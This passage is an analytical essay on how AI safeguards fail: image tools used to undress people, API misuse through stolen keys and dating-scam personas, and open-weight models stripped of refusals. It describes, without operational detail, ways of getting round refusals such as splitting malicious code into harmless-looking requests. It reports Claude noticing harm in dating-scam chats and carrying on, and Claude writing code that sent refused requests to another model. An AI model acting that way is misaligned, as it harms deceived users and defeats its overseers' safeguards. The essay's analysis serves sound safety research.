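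Moving xAI's whole safety team from weapons to images would have done little good if management wanted Grok to make sexual content. Former employees describe managers who heard the warnings and loosened the rules anyway. The company had at least thought about the subject, since by November 2025 it listed a filter for child sexual abuse material. The best argument on the other side is that the safety team, perhaps two or three people, may have been too busy with cyberweapons and bioweapons to work on images.

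The episode is better evidence that visibility affects which safeguards a company adds. X put its strictest limits on Grok's public account, where journalists and researchers could count the pictures, and private use in the app continued. Bueno de Mesquita's model of governments and voters would predict something like this. X may have had a good reason to start with the public account, since a public picture usually hurts the victim more because it spreads. But that doesn't explain why Americans could still make such pictures in the app after the announcement, as Siddiqui and colleagues found. xAI had promised to block them in the app only where they were illegal.

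In either case, the choice was between two parts of an image service. A company that cares mostly about what outsiders can see might neglect private image generation even if its chatbot never refused anything.

### Image safeguards at stricter companies

OpenAI and Google are a better test because their chatbots have much stricter rules than Grok's, and they also offer image tools. Their image safeguards fail too. In December 2025, shortly before the Grok surge, Shopifreaks' *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (2025) reported that Reddit users were trading ways to get the two companies' tools to undress women in photos, which both companies' policies prohibited. Recent updates had made the edits more realistic, so each failure could do more damage.

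According to Legal Service India, Google replied that it bans sexually explicit content and keeps improving its systems. OpenAI said it bans altering someone's likeness without consent, but acknowledged that it had relaxed some limits on adult bodies earlier in 2025. Relaxing them was a decision about what the product should allow. It may have been a bad decision, but the admission gives no reason to think OpenAI made it because its staff were busy with chatbot refusals.

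After the Grok scandal, a cybersecurity firm found that carefully written prompts could still get ChatGPT to create intimate images. According to *OpenAI and Google take steps to avoid abusive AI imagery*, OpenAI fixed the flaw, and both OpenAI and Google said they were working with outside researchers to strengthen their safeguards. Outsiders can test an image tool as easily as a chatbot, so a company has much the same reason to fix both.

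Simple requests usually fail on these tools. A July 2026 study by AI Forensics found that ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Gemini blocked plain requests to undress women, while seven of nine leading downloadable image models complied, according to AInauten's *Hugging Face is being used to easily undress women and children*. DALL-E, an OpenAI image generator, checks both the user's request and the finished picture. Hany Farid, an expert on fake media at the University of California, Berkeley, called its safeguards "pretty good" in 404 Media's *Chinese AI video generators unleash a flood of new nonconsensual porn*.

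The companies with stricter chatbots also seem to have stricter image tools. If work on refusals used much of a fixed safety budget, the opposite would be more likely. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a company that worries more about misuse may spend more on all its safety work, and work on refusals could still leave less of that larger budget for image tools.

In these products, the main image safeguard is often the model's refusal. ChatGPT users ask for pictures in the same conversation as everything else, and the model can decline those requests as it does any other. *Unveiled by a Prompt* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an October 2026 test in which the Guardian gave four chatbots an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab. ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab when asked. Gemini declined at first, then removed it when the reporter asked for the woman to look more "western".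 ChatGPT and Grok both refused to remove a woman's dress, although Grok offered a less explicit version, which could have meant underwear. All the companies declined to comment.

The refusals blocked nudity but not the removal of a hijab without consent. More staff might not change that, because the companies would first have to decide that such an edit is harmful. The same test also shows that a company can prevent image misuse by not offering image tools. Anthropic's Claude models, which refused harmless protein questions most often, don't make or edit pictures at all.

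Tests of political images suggest that safeguards can also get weaker over time. Ahmed and Doyle's *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (2026), published by the Brennan Center for Justice, repeated the center's spring tests of six image generators in October, shortly before the US midterm elections. Only one company had made real improvements to safety, and the tools overall had become more likely to create fake election images. Work on refusals could have caused this decline only if companies had moved effort into it between spring and autumn, and the test results can't show whether they did.

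Competition is at least as plausible an explanation. David Evan Harris, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told Siddiqui and colleagues that most companies at first avoided realistic images of real people but were now dropping those limits to show that their products were growing and that people would pay for them. The same pressure gives a company a reason to loosen its chatbot's refusals.

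## Misuse through APIs and what incident records miss

Outsiders could count Grok's sexualized images because Grok posted them on X. Misuse through an API, where a customer's own software calls the model, usually isn't visible to outsiders, so most of what the public knows about it comes from the companies that sell access.

### What the customer's software adds

In a chatbot app, a person types a request and reads the reply. With an API, the customer's software assembles the request, often with standing instructions that the end user never sees. The software might then show the reply to someone under another brand name, feed it into the next request, or run it as code. The provider can usually see the text going in and out, but not the product the customer has built around it.

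Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. About three in four profiles were AI personas run by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages. Users had to pay to keep chatting. The studio also hired real people for video calls, which made the apps more convincing, and used other companies' AI models to suggest replies and edit profile pictures.

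The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Anthropic found that the deception and the charges were "not visible from inside any exchange", and Claude stayed in character in nearly every conversation Anthropic sampled. But Claude sometimes had enough information to object. In a few conversations, including some with users who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognized the harm in its written reasoning and carried on, although a refusal could have helped those users.

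Misusers also divide a job into parts that look harmless. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose openly malicious requests ChatGPT refused. The developer then asked for ordinary-looking pieces of code instead, and probably assembled them elsewhere. An Iranian spyware developer did much the same with Claude. According to Anthropic, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less well when the developer spread the work over smaller, later sessions. Both developers used chatbot accounts, so this method doesn't require an API, but an API lets a program divide the work and send out the parts in bulk.

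### Stolen and resold access

A customer's software identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who gets hold of the key can send requests in the customer's name and at the customer's expense.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network whose members collected login details that customers had exposed publicly and used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They altered what the services would produce, then resold access along with instructions for making harmful content. The buyers mostly made sexual images of celebrities.

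In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people, and a court order let it seize a website the network relied on. Suspected members then emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. By February 2025 the company had named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. In its amended complaint, Microsoft alleges that the person in Iran controlled stolen Azure keys. A lawsuit is slow and expensive, but closing the accounts would have punished the customers whose details the network had stolen.

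In a more recent case, one French-speaking activist spent a month in spring 2026 attacking European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist ran the whole campaign on Claude API keys stolen from other customers. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. The activist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions, and also used Claude to build a website where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement.

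Criminals now trade this kind of access. Brokers sell stolen keys to resellers, who use each one until its credit runs out. Some resellers also defraud their customers. Anthropic found one group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their real Claude logins. Security Affairs' *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI for cyber recon and attacks* describes a product called Xanthorox, which its sellers presented as a custom-built AI for malware and phishing but which ran on a combination of commercial and open-source AI tools. Someone investigating an attack made with Xanthorox could easily blame the wrong model.

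### Why an account's history helps

A request for code that reads saved passwords could come from a thief or from someone writing a password manager. OpenAI calls such requests a "gray zone" and says it looks for patterns of behavior instead of judging each exchange separately. The malware developer, for example, kept returning to the same code across several conversations, which suggested a continuing project. OpenAI also linked the developer's accounts to posts in a Telegram channel for criminals.

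Some invented figures show how quickly evidence can build up. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a criminal, and criminals are 20 times as likely as honest users to ask for a certain kind of code. When an account asks for it, the chance that the owner is a criminal rises from 0.1% to about 2%. A filter that blocked everyone who asked would therefore block about 50 honest users for each criminal. Now suppose the same account makes three different requests, each 20 times as likely to come from a criminal. The odds multiply:

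odds of a criminal = 1/999 × 20 × 20 × 20 ≈ 8 to 1

That is a chance of about 89%. The calculation assumes that an honest user who makes one of these requests is no more likely than other honest users to make the rest. That assumption is too optimistic, since a professional security tester might make all three in an afternoon. An analyst therefore also needs evidence from outside the requests, such as proof of the customer's identity.

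*AI safety is not a model property* adds that analysts can use an actual attack as evidence of intent. If fake accounts start posting a batch of comments that a user generated last week, the user's purpose is much clearer than it was when a filter had to decide whether to block the request. The essay also suggests that the risk of suspension or prosecution may deter some people, though it has no data on how many.

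An account's history is most useful when one account belongs to one person. The Iranian developer spread the work across 16 separate sets of free accounts. Anthropic also found a reseller using a single account to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The activist with the stolen keys switched between them so that the requests would blend in with the key owners' normal traffic. Some API services promise not to keep the content of requests, so there is no history to read.

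Identity checks make it harder to open hundreds of accounts under false names. When Anthropic detects signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, it can require the account holder to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. These checks do little against stolen keys, because the real customer may already have passed.

### What happens after a ban

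In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. Anthropic investigated further, partly because the work was planned for a military research institute.

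Investigators found a platform that gave covert access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm. It banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised users' locations, and informed governments and other AI companies, but the platform's operator was back within days.

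The platform had also developed a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Its developer later wrote a test that failed if any of those requests reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer had described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

This is unusually direct evidence of substitution. It also shows that a filter can make account enforcement easier, since the blocked request led investigators to the platform. But once the platform sent its riskiest requests elsewhere, Anthropic could no longer see them. A stricter filter may give a company more leads at first, then fewer once misusers learn to avoid it.

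Sharing leads is the safeguard best suited to people who switch AI companies, because the next company can use the leads to identify them. After Anthropic published details of an influence operation in 2025, OpenAI recognized the people behind it as users it had banned the year before. In the dating-app case, Anthropic passed information to the other AI companies whose models the studio had used, and to Apple and Google, which run the app stores.

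None of this undoes what a model has already helped someone build. A consultant in Mali used Claude to develop a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on local models on the service's own premises. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from using Claude to develop it further, but the system kept running.

### How much harm the companies can see

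A provider can read a scammer's requests without knowing whether anyone lost money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam that targeted Indonesian men and very likely operated from Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service. They also used the API to automate part of the scam, including with a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent men to Telegram. Human scammers there pressed the men to pay for a series of invented tasks and fees.

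The scammers asked ChatGPT to write daily reports that listed each victim and how much they hoped to get in a final payment. At least one user who wanted tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. It thinks the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but most of its evidence is what the scammers typed. It couldn't verify their figures, which scam workers reporting to a boss may well exaggerate.

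Google can sometimes see more of what happens after someone misuses its model. SecurityBrief UK describes a case from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) in which an unidentified group used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account credentials. Google later saw phishing attempts against the same accounts, with a focus on Ukraine and the defense sector, and disabled the group's assets. The tracker's May 2026 edition also drew on the work of Mandiant, a Google business that helps companies respond to break-ins. A company that both runs a model and investigates attacks has a much better chance of connecting an attack to misuse of the model.

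Anthropic says it can't see what happens to an influence operation after it goes live, so it relies on public sources and other platforms to find out. Most of the influence content it found drew little or no genuine engagement, and it banned several operations before they could build an audience. Those bans may have prevented harm, so the cases are useful evidence about safeguards but a poor measure of how much harm AI has done.

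### How cases get into the reports

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company finds cases through its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. It found one account that produced Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic only after a tip from a group that tracks Russia's Wagner mercenaries. Anthropic is probably less likely to find operations that no outside group is watching.

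The companies then choose what to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose only banned accounts with enough detail to study the attackers' methods, so the sample probably overrepresents people who used Claude heavily.

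A company's own interests can also affect the choice. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), its June threat report, covers two Chinese campaigns. One criticized the building of American data centers, and the other had links to accounts that spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. Neither gained much of an audience. The campaigns may well show what Chinese operators are trying out, as OpenAI says, but it's hard to believe they were among the most harmful uses of ChatGPT that spring.

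In one of its biology investigations, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This method is more informative than collecting striking cases because it covers a defined group over a fixed period and counts the harmless work too, which gives some idea of how common worrying research is within that group. But the search covered only activity that Anthropic could link to those institutions.

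In early 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that developers had published too little for anyone to know how well their monitoring worked. Developers have since published far more cases of people they caught misusing their models, but those cases don't show how many others went undetected.

### Public trackers and databases

Independent records avoid some of these problems because AI companies don't control what goes into them. For example, Tech Against Terrorism keeps a tracker of more than 30 plots and attacks that involved at least 11 different AI tools. The tracker covers only publicly known cases. Arrests and prosecutions reveal what someone did months or years earlier, often with an older model, and they leave out anyone the police never charged.

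Cases involving a downloaded model are especially easy to miss. No provider has a copy of the conversation, so investigators need the suspect's computer, which may no longer have a copy either.

General incident databases depend mostly on press reports. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and groups published reports by incident. Its record of the network that Microsoft sued includes the text of a news article, so it adds little to what Microsoft had already disclosed. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that links each incident to news articles and uses AI to summarize it and classify the harm.

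*Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* is a single entry in the OECD's incident database, but it covers about 3 million images. Anyone who counts entries would give it the same weight as an entry about one fraudulent video. Its AI-written summary also describes all 3 million images as non-consensual, which the original estimate did not establish. Researchers who use such a database should check the original reports.

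The sources also use different units. Anthropic's analysis counts accounts, OpenAI counts networks, the terrorism tracker counts plots and attacks, and the OECD counts incidents. Adding these counts together would produce a meaningless total and count some cases twice.

### How missing cases can reverse a ranking

Suppose a database contains 90 cases of misuse through chatbots and 10 through open-weight models. It would be natural to conclude that chatbots are the much bigger problem. But the database contains only the cases that somebody detected and reported, so the true number is:

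actual cases = recorded cases ÷ share of cases that get recorded

An incident database might contain 90 cases of chatbot misuse and 10 cases of open-weight model misuse. If it captures 30% of chatbot cases but only 2% of open-weight cases, the actual totals are 300 and 500. Open-weight models would then account for more misuse, despite appearing in only a tenth of the records.

These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The table keeps the chatbot figure at 300 and changes only the share of open-weight cases that get recorded.

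| Share of open-weight cases recorded | Actual cases implied by 10 records | Channel with more misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | Chatbots |
| 5% | 200 | Chatbots |
| 2% | 500 | Open-weight models |
| 1% | 1,000 | Open-weight models |

The ranking reverses when chatbot cases are more than nine times as likely as open-weight cases to be recorded, because the database holds nine times as many chatbot cases. Here that happens when the share of open-weight cases recorded falls below about 3.3%. A gap that large is plausible, since a chatbot's provider can search its own logs and the developer of a downloaded model has none. But this doesn't establish that the gap exists, and any channel can be made to look like the worst by assuming that a low enough share of its cases is recorded.

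The small number of records adds to the uncertainty. Chance alone could easily have produced 7 or 13 open-weight cases instead of 10. If 2% of cases are recorded, those counts would imply 350 or 650 actual cases. The totals also count a crude fake photo and a murder plot as one case each.

There is some evidence that the hidden cases exist. In autumn 2025, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same person asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The person also pasted in other reports, which mentioned Chinese open-weight models running on local computers. OpenAI learned about those models only because someone on the operation wanted help with reports, so a more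 careful user would have left no trace of them in OpenAI's logs.

The campaign seems to have had little effect. The videos OpenAI found had no more than four views each, and most of the social media posts got no response. So an operation can continue despite a refusal and still do hardly any harm, and counting it as one more case of misuse would exaggerate its importance.

AI companies could measure part of what they miss. A company could pay testers to pose as scammers on its API, without telling the enforcement team which accounts were theirs, and count how many the team caught. If the team caught 12 out of 40, the estimated detection rate for that kind of scam would be 30%. Real scammers might be better or worse at hiding, but a rough figure would make the company's threat reports easier to interpret.

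That test won't work for open-weight models, because there is no enforcement team to test. Researchers would have to start from the harm instead. They could, for example, take a random sample of fraud investigations in which police had seized the suspects' computers and record which AI tools were on them. The sample would leave out people the police never caught, but it wouldn't depend on any AI company's logs.

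## Downloadable models whose refusals can be removed

Nobody can monitor or recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so refusals are among the few safeguards left, and people can remove those too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the weights.

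Removing a model's refusals is also cheap. In a study cited by Transformer's late 2024 article *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction*, stripping the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 cost $200. People who don't want to do the work can download a copy that someone else has stripped. Transformer called Meta's safeguards "simply theatre". When Reuters found that the Chinese military had built tools on Llama, Meta replied that its usage policy prohibited this, but the company had no way to enforce the policy.

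The criticism that these safeguards are just for show fits the usage policy very well. It fits the refusals less well, because an unaltered model can still refuse someone who doesn't know that copies with the refusals removed exist. Llama isn't a great example of this, though, since Llama 3.3 refused almost nothing in the protein-design tests.

### How common stripped models are

The most detailed count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 3,471 original models with their refusals removed on Hugging Face, plus 8,164 compressed copies that people can run on ordinary computers. In May 2026, NPR reported a lower total of over 6,000 models, up from about 600 in 2024, but it counted only models altered by one popular method.

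Before November 2025, people published about 89 new models with their refusals removed each month. Then a programmer released a free tool that automates the removal, and the number rose to about 338 a month. NPR reports that the tool can finish in a few minutes.

The copies make stripped models very hard to get rid of. If Hugging Face deletes an original, its copies remain under other accounts and on other sites. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, so a hosting company could remove many of them quickly, but anyone who had saved one could upload it again.

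These counts don't show how many people use the models or how dangerous the models are. About 41% of the entries are small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). These models run on a laptop but are much weaker than the leading models, and having more of them doesn't make them more capable.

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications that used or recommended a stripped model. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, with purposes such as hacking or fraud, and the rest as ambiguous. An AI model did much of the sorting in this research, so the percentages may be imprecise. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, months before the automated stripping tool came out, when a popular service was making models easier to install. Ease of installation seems to have mattered more to programmers than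 the number of stripped models available.

### Sexual images of children

The best-documented harm from open-weight models is child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organization that finds this material and works to remove it, calls open-source models offenders' "tool of choice" in *Harm without limits* (2026).

Besides removing refusals from image models, offenders train them further on images of abuse or of particular children, which adds an ability the developer never intended. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 of these custom models on one dark web forum, including some made to depict known abuse victims and child actors.

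In the first half of 2026, the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as child sexual abuse material, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the figure for all of 2025 as 4,512. The half-year figure is higher than the 2025 figure for still images, but lower than the IWF's 2025 total of 8,029, which includes 3,443 videos. News reports nevertheless said that it had passed the previous year's total.

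The IWF had recorded only 13 such videos in 2024. Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a combined total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025, which implies about 7,000 in 2024 and a rise of only about 15% in 2025. Still images fell by about a third in 2025, which fits the analysts' impression that offenders switched from stills to video after developers released several open-source video models that year. The new models may have changed the type of material offenders made more than the amount, but the change was for the worse, since 65% of the videos fell into the most severe legal category. The 2026 figures show that the fall in still images didn't last.

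The IWF warns that its counts depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The totals also don't separate open-weight tools from closed ones, so they can't show how much of the increase came from downloaded models. Children can report sexual images of themselves through a British service. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* counts 420 such reports involving suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The children may not know what tool someone used, and some of the fakes may not involve AI.

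### Fraud and malware

For fraud and malware, supply and demand are better documented than damage. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models and offered services such as sexual role-play, hacking help and malicious code. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. On three underground forums, experienced users were teaching newcomers to build cheap alternatives to the chatbots that criminals sell.

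Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models, but that count includes models that never had safeguards. The most popular, with over 19 million downloads, was a general-purpose model from the French company Mistral that other developers build on, so its downloads don't measure how many people were trying to avoid refusals.

There are also a few reports of actual attacks. According to Transformer, the security firm CrowdStrike suspected that a hacker had used Llama 2 against a North American financial company in 2023. Another firm found a ransomware hacker who used Llama to sort stolen data. A hacker wouldn't necessarily need a model with its refusals removed for that, since sorting documents is an ordinary request. NPR describes a more direct case, in which someone on a cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another user recommended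 the automated tool for removing refusals. It isn't known whether the calls happened.

### The Kimi K3 evaluation

The danger from an open-weight model also depends on what it can do. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had put the model online and planned to publish the weights within days.

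In the main test, each model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models, all closed, reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model before Kimi K3, reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

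The gap was wider on another test, which gave the models 41 known flaws in software used by the Chrome browser. The leading closed models ran their own code on the target, the most serious outcome, for about 20 of the flaws on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw, or from attempting offensive operations. The testers hadn't removed the model's refusals, so someone who wanted to misuse it might not need to remove them either, at least for cyberattacks.

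The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public would get less help from those models. The simulated network also had no active defenders and contained a route deliberately left open for the attacker. The result shows that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended network once someone gives it a way in, but it doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

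AISI's own analysis, which didn't include Kimi K3, put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The institute regards this gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. Open models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two older Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a DeepSeek model, which didn't get as far.

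Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with Western cybersecurity agencies that it's no longer possible to keep AI's offensive abilities away from malicious users. The Kimi K3 results suggest that this is overstated for the strongest abilities. It's about right for the abilities closed models had half a year earlier, which is still a good reason to fix flaws quickly.

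### Whether stripped models suit terrorists

Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, argued in 2026 that a model stripped of its refusals is a nearly ideal technology for terrorists. It is cheap, simple to use and easy to adapt. It also needs no account, leaves no record for a provider to inspect, and can't be withdrawn.

Hadley was partly responding to Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, who had argued that AI would make terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. They pointed out that many of the predicted threats were hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, simple and accessible tools. Hadley agreed with nearly all of this but thought it made stripped models more worrying, because they are also cheap, simple and accessible.

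Hadley can be right that terrorists adopt stripped models even if the skeptics are right that the models don't make them much more dangerous. For example, a group might use one to translate propaganda in an hour instead of a day. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need evidence about what attackers have done with a stripped model that they couldn't have done without one.

Hadley is more worried about people who radicalize themselves online than about organized groups. Someone planning an attack alone might get encouragement from a model as well as information, and that encouragement could build gradually over a long conversation. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher, told NPR that some models whose refusals have been removed respond to talk of building a bomb with cheerful enthusiasm. Such encouragement seems a more plausible danger than a single answer that turns a novice into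 a bomb maker, but it's much harder to measure.

Hadley's argument is weakest where it suggests that a stripped model can be cheap, private and highly capable all at once. As Hadley acknowledges, the largest open-weight models won't run on most people's home computers, so someone with a laptop has to settle for a small model. Removing refusals can also make a model perform worse. Hadley replies that somebody could run a large stripped model as an online service in a permissive country. That would solve the hardware problem, but the user would again depend on a company that could keep records.

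### Marginal risk

Even if terrorists and criminals use a downloaded model, publishing it may not have made much difference. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it doesn't

This is broader than uplift, which is how much a model helps one person. A release can also add harm by attracting people who would otherwise never have tried to cause it.

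Downloadable models may pose a high marginal risk for fake intimate images. Closed image tools from the stricter companies block most plain requests to undress someone, and making a convincing fake by hand takes skill, so a downloadable model can give many people an ability they didn't have. The finished picture is itself the harm, so others have no later chance to prevent it. The marginal risk is lower when a closed tool does the same thing for free, as Grok did in January 2026.

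The added risk is probably lower for phishing, because closed models already write persuasive emails for almost anyone, and the scammer still has to get past email filters, fool the victim and collect the money. A downloaded model offers privacy and saves on fees, which may matter to a large operation but doesn't remove those obstacles. For cyberattacks, the added risk depends largely on how far open models lag behind closed ones and how well defenders use that time.

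Marginal risk also depends on what other developers have already published. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people in a city would make fake nudes if no open-weight tool existed, 900 would if there were one, and 910 would if there were two. The first release adds 800 people and the second adds 10. If two developers each expect the other to publish, both can honestly say that their own release adds only 10, but together they add 810. Reviewers who judge each release separately can therefore approve every one and still miss most of the harm.

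An estimate of the harm from releasing a downloadable model also has to include future misuse, because the developer can't withdraw the model after someone discovers a new way to misuse it. A closed model with the same abilities might cause as much harm in its first month but less over five years.

### Safeguards before release

A developer loses most of its control over a model on release, so the useful work has to come earlier. One option is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal if someone removes its refusals. NPR reports early research in which removing material on biological weapons reduced how often a model gave potentially harmful answers. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a November update to the international report, describes filtering as more robust but concludes that safeguards for open-weight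 models in general "remain immature".

Filtering works best for specialized knowledge that ordinary users rarely need. It can't prevent phishing, which takes only ordinary writing. Image models combine ideas they have learned separately, so a developer that wants to prevent sexual images of children may have to leave all sexual images out of the training data. Even then, offenders can train the model further on the missing material, as those on the dark web forum did. Filtering would make their work harder and might stop people who lack the skill or the images.

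Developers can also test their own models before publishing them by retraining them to remove the safeguards, then measuring how much they help with misuse. If the retrained model is no more useful for this than models people can already download, the release adds little risk. If it is much more useful, the developer can delay the release. Hadley wants every developer of a leading open-weight model to run this test and publish the results, and thinks a competent team could find out in a few weeks whether such a model's safeguards can be removed.

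A model that passes this test may still fail later, because outsiders have years to attack it and can use methods that didn't exist at release. Defenses have a poor record so far. *Fool's Gold* (2026), which proposes a new defense, cites research that broke two earlier ones.

In a staged release, the developer keeps control of the model for a while before publishing the weights. Kimi K3 went online on July 16, the two governments reported their results on July 23, and Moonshot published the weights on July 27. In those eleven days, outsiders found that the safeguards didn't stop offensive cyber work, but Moonshot released the weights on schedule. A staged release reduces risk only if the developer is willing to change its plans or someone else can force it to.

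After a model is released, the companies that host it are the next ones who can act. Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face intervened against uncensored models only when users reported them, and that a third of the uncensored models on the site had spread to other platforms. Stricter hosting rules would mostly inconvenience casual users. The developer of the automated stripping tool told NPR that he is working to keep it available if the big platforms take down stripped models. Duties on companies that run models for paying customers could work better, because those companies can check their customers' accounts. 10a Labs found one business that had commissioned its own uncensored model and sells access to it.

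### What open release is good for

Any of these rules could also restrict legitimate uses. AISI notes that an organization can run an open-weight model without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research requires access to the weights. Hugging Face's security team benefited from open weights when commercial services blocked its attack logs. Even models whose refusals have been removed have legitimate uses, such as helping police simulate possible terrorist attacks.

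Another benefit is price. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would most hurt British firms that can't afford the leading American services. It cites an estimate that about 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. These benefits are a good reason to oppose a general ban, but they don't justify a developer publishing a model without first testing what it does with its refusals removed.

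### Who could protect this channel

Even if Anthropic moved everyone who works on Claude's refusals to open-weight safety, they couldn't add a filter to a model from Moonshot. They could study training methods that are harder to reverse, share what they learn about attackers, or help defenders fix flaws. But other companies would have to adopt the training methods, and a company that gains nothing from this work may leave it to others.

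The argument is different for companies that sell closed models and also publish open ones. Google is the clearest example. Its Gemma family accounts for 17% of the stripped models of Western origin whose source 10a Labs could identify, second to Meta's Llama at 52%. Google decides how much to spend on Gemini's refusals and how much on making Gemma harder to misuse, so the first could crowd out the second. The 17% figure doesn't show that this happened, since people also strip Gemma models because they are good and widely available.

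For downloadable models, weak protection looks for the most part more like a failure of the field or of the law. The UK has made it a crime to adapt or distribute AI models designed to produce child sexual abuse material. But the IWF notes that no British law requires companies to test their models before release, and as of March 2026 no US federal law explicitly banned models made for this purpose. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found significant gaps in the EU's rules, because many standard safeguards stop working once the developer loses control of the model. It recommends that regulators focus on specific dangerous abilities instead of whole models, which would leave most open releases alone.

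### Whether strict chatbots push people to stripped models

Refusals by closed companies' models might still drive people to downloadable models with their refusals stripped out. Some people do leave because of refusals. The scammer on the cybercrime forum wanted a way around a model's guardrails, and the person who built the stripping tool told NPR that he objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable. Security workers have also turned to open-weight models after false refusals, but usually to ordinary ones like GLM-5.2 rather than stripped ones.

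The IWF's evidence suggests that people who make child sexual abuse material choose open models for a different reason, which is to avoid being traced. On the dark web forums it monitors, offenders warn each other against cloud tools such as Grok because a company could keep their data. Some forums ban members who use these tools to make abuse images. The IWF also lists unrestricted prompting among the attractions of open models, so refusals may play some part. But these offenders would probably avoid a closed tool that kept records, even if it never refused.

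Elsewhere, people may choose downloadable models for reasons other than refusals, including price, privacy and convenience. 10a Labs found that new applications multiplied once models became easier to install, which supports convenience as an explanation, but it didn't compare the timing with changes in chatbots' refusals. Researchers could do that by tracking downloads of stripped models before and after a popular chatbot suddenly became stricter, as Claude did on protein questions between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A jump in downloads would suggest that refusals lead people to use stripped models, especially if downloads of ordinary open models didn't jump as well.

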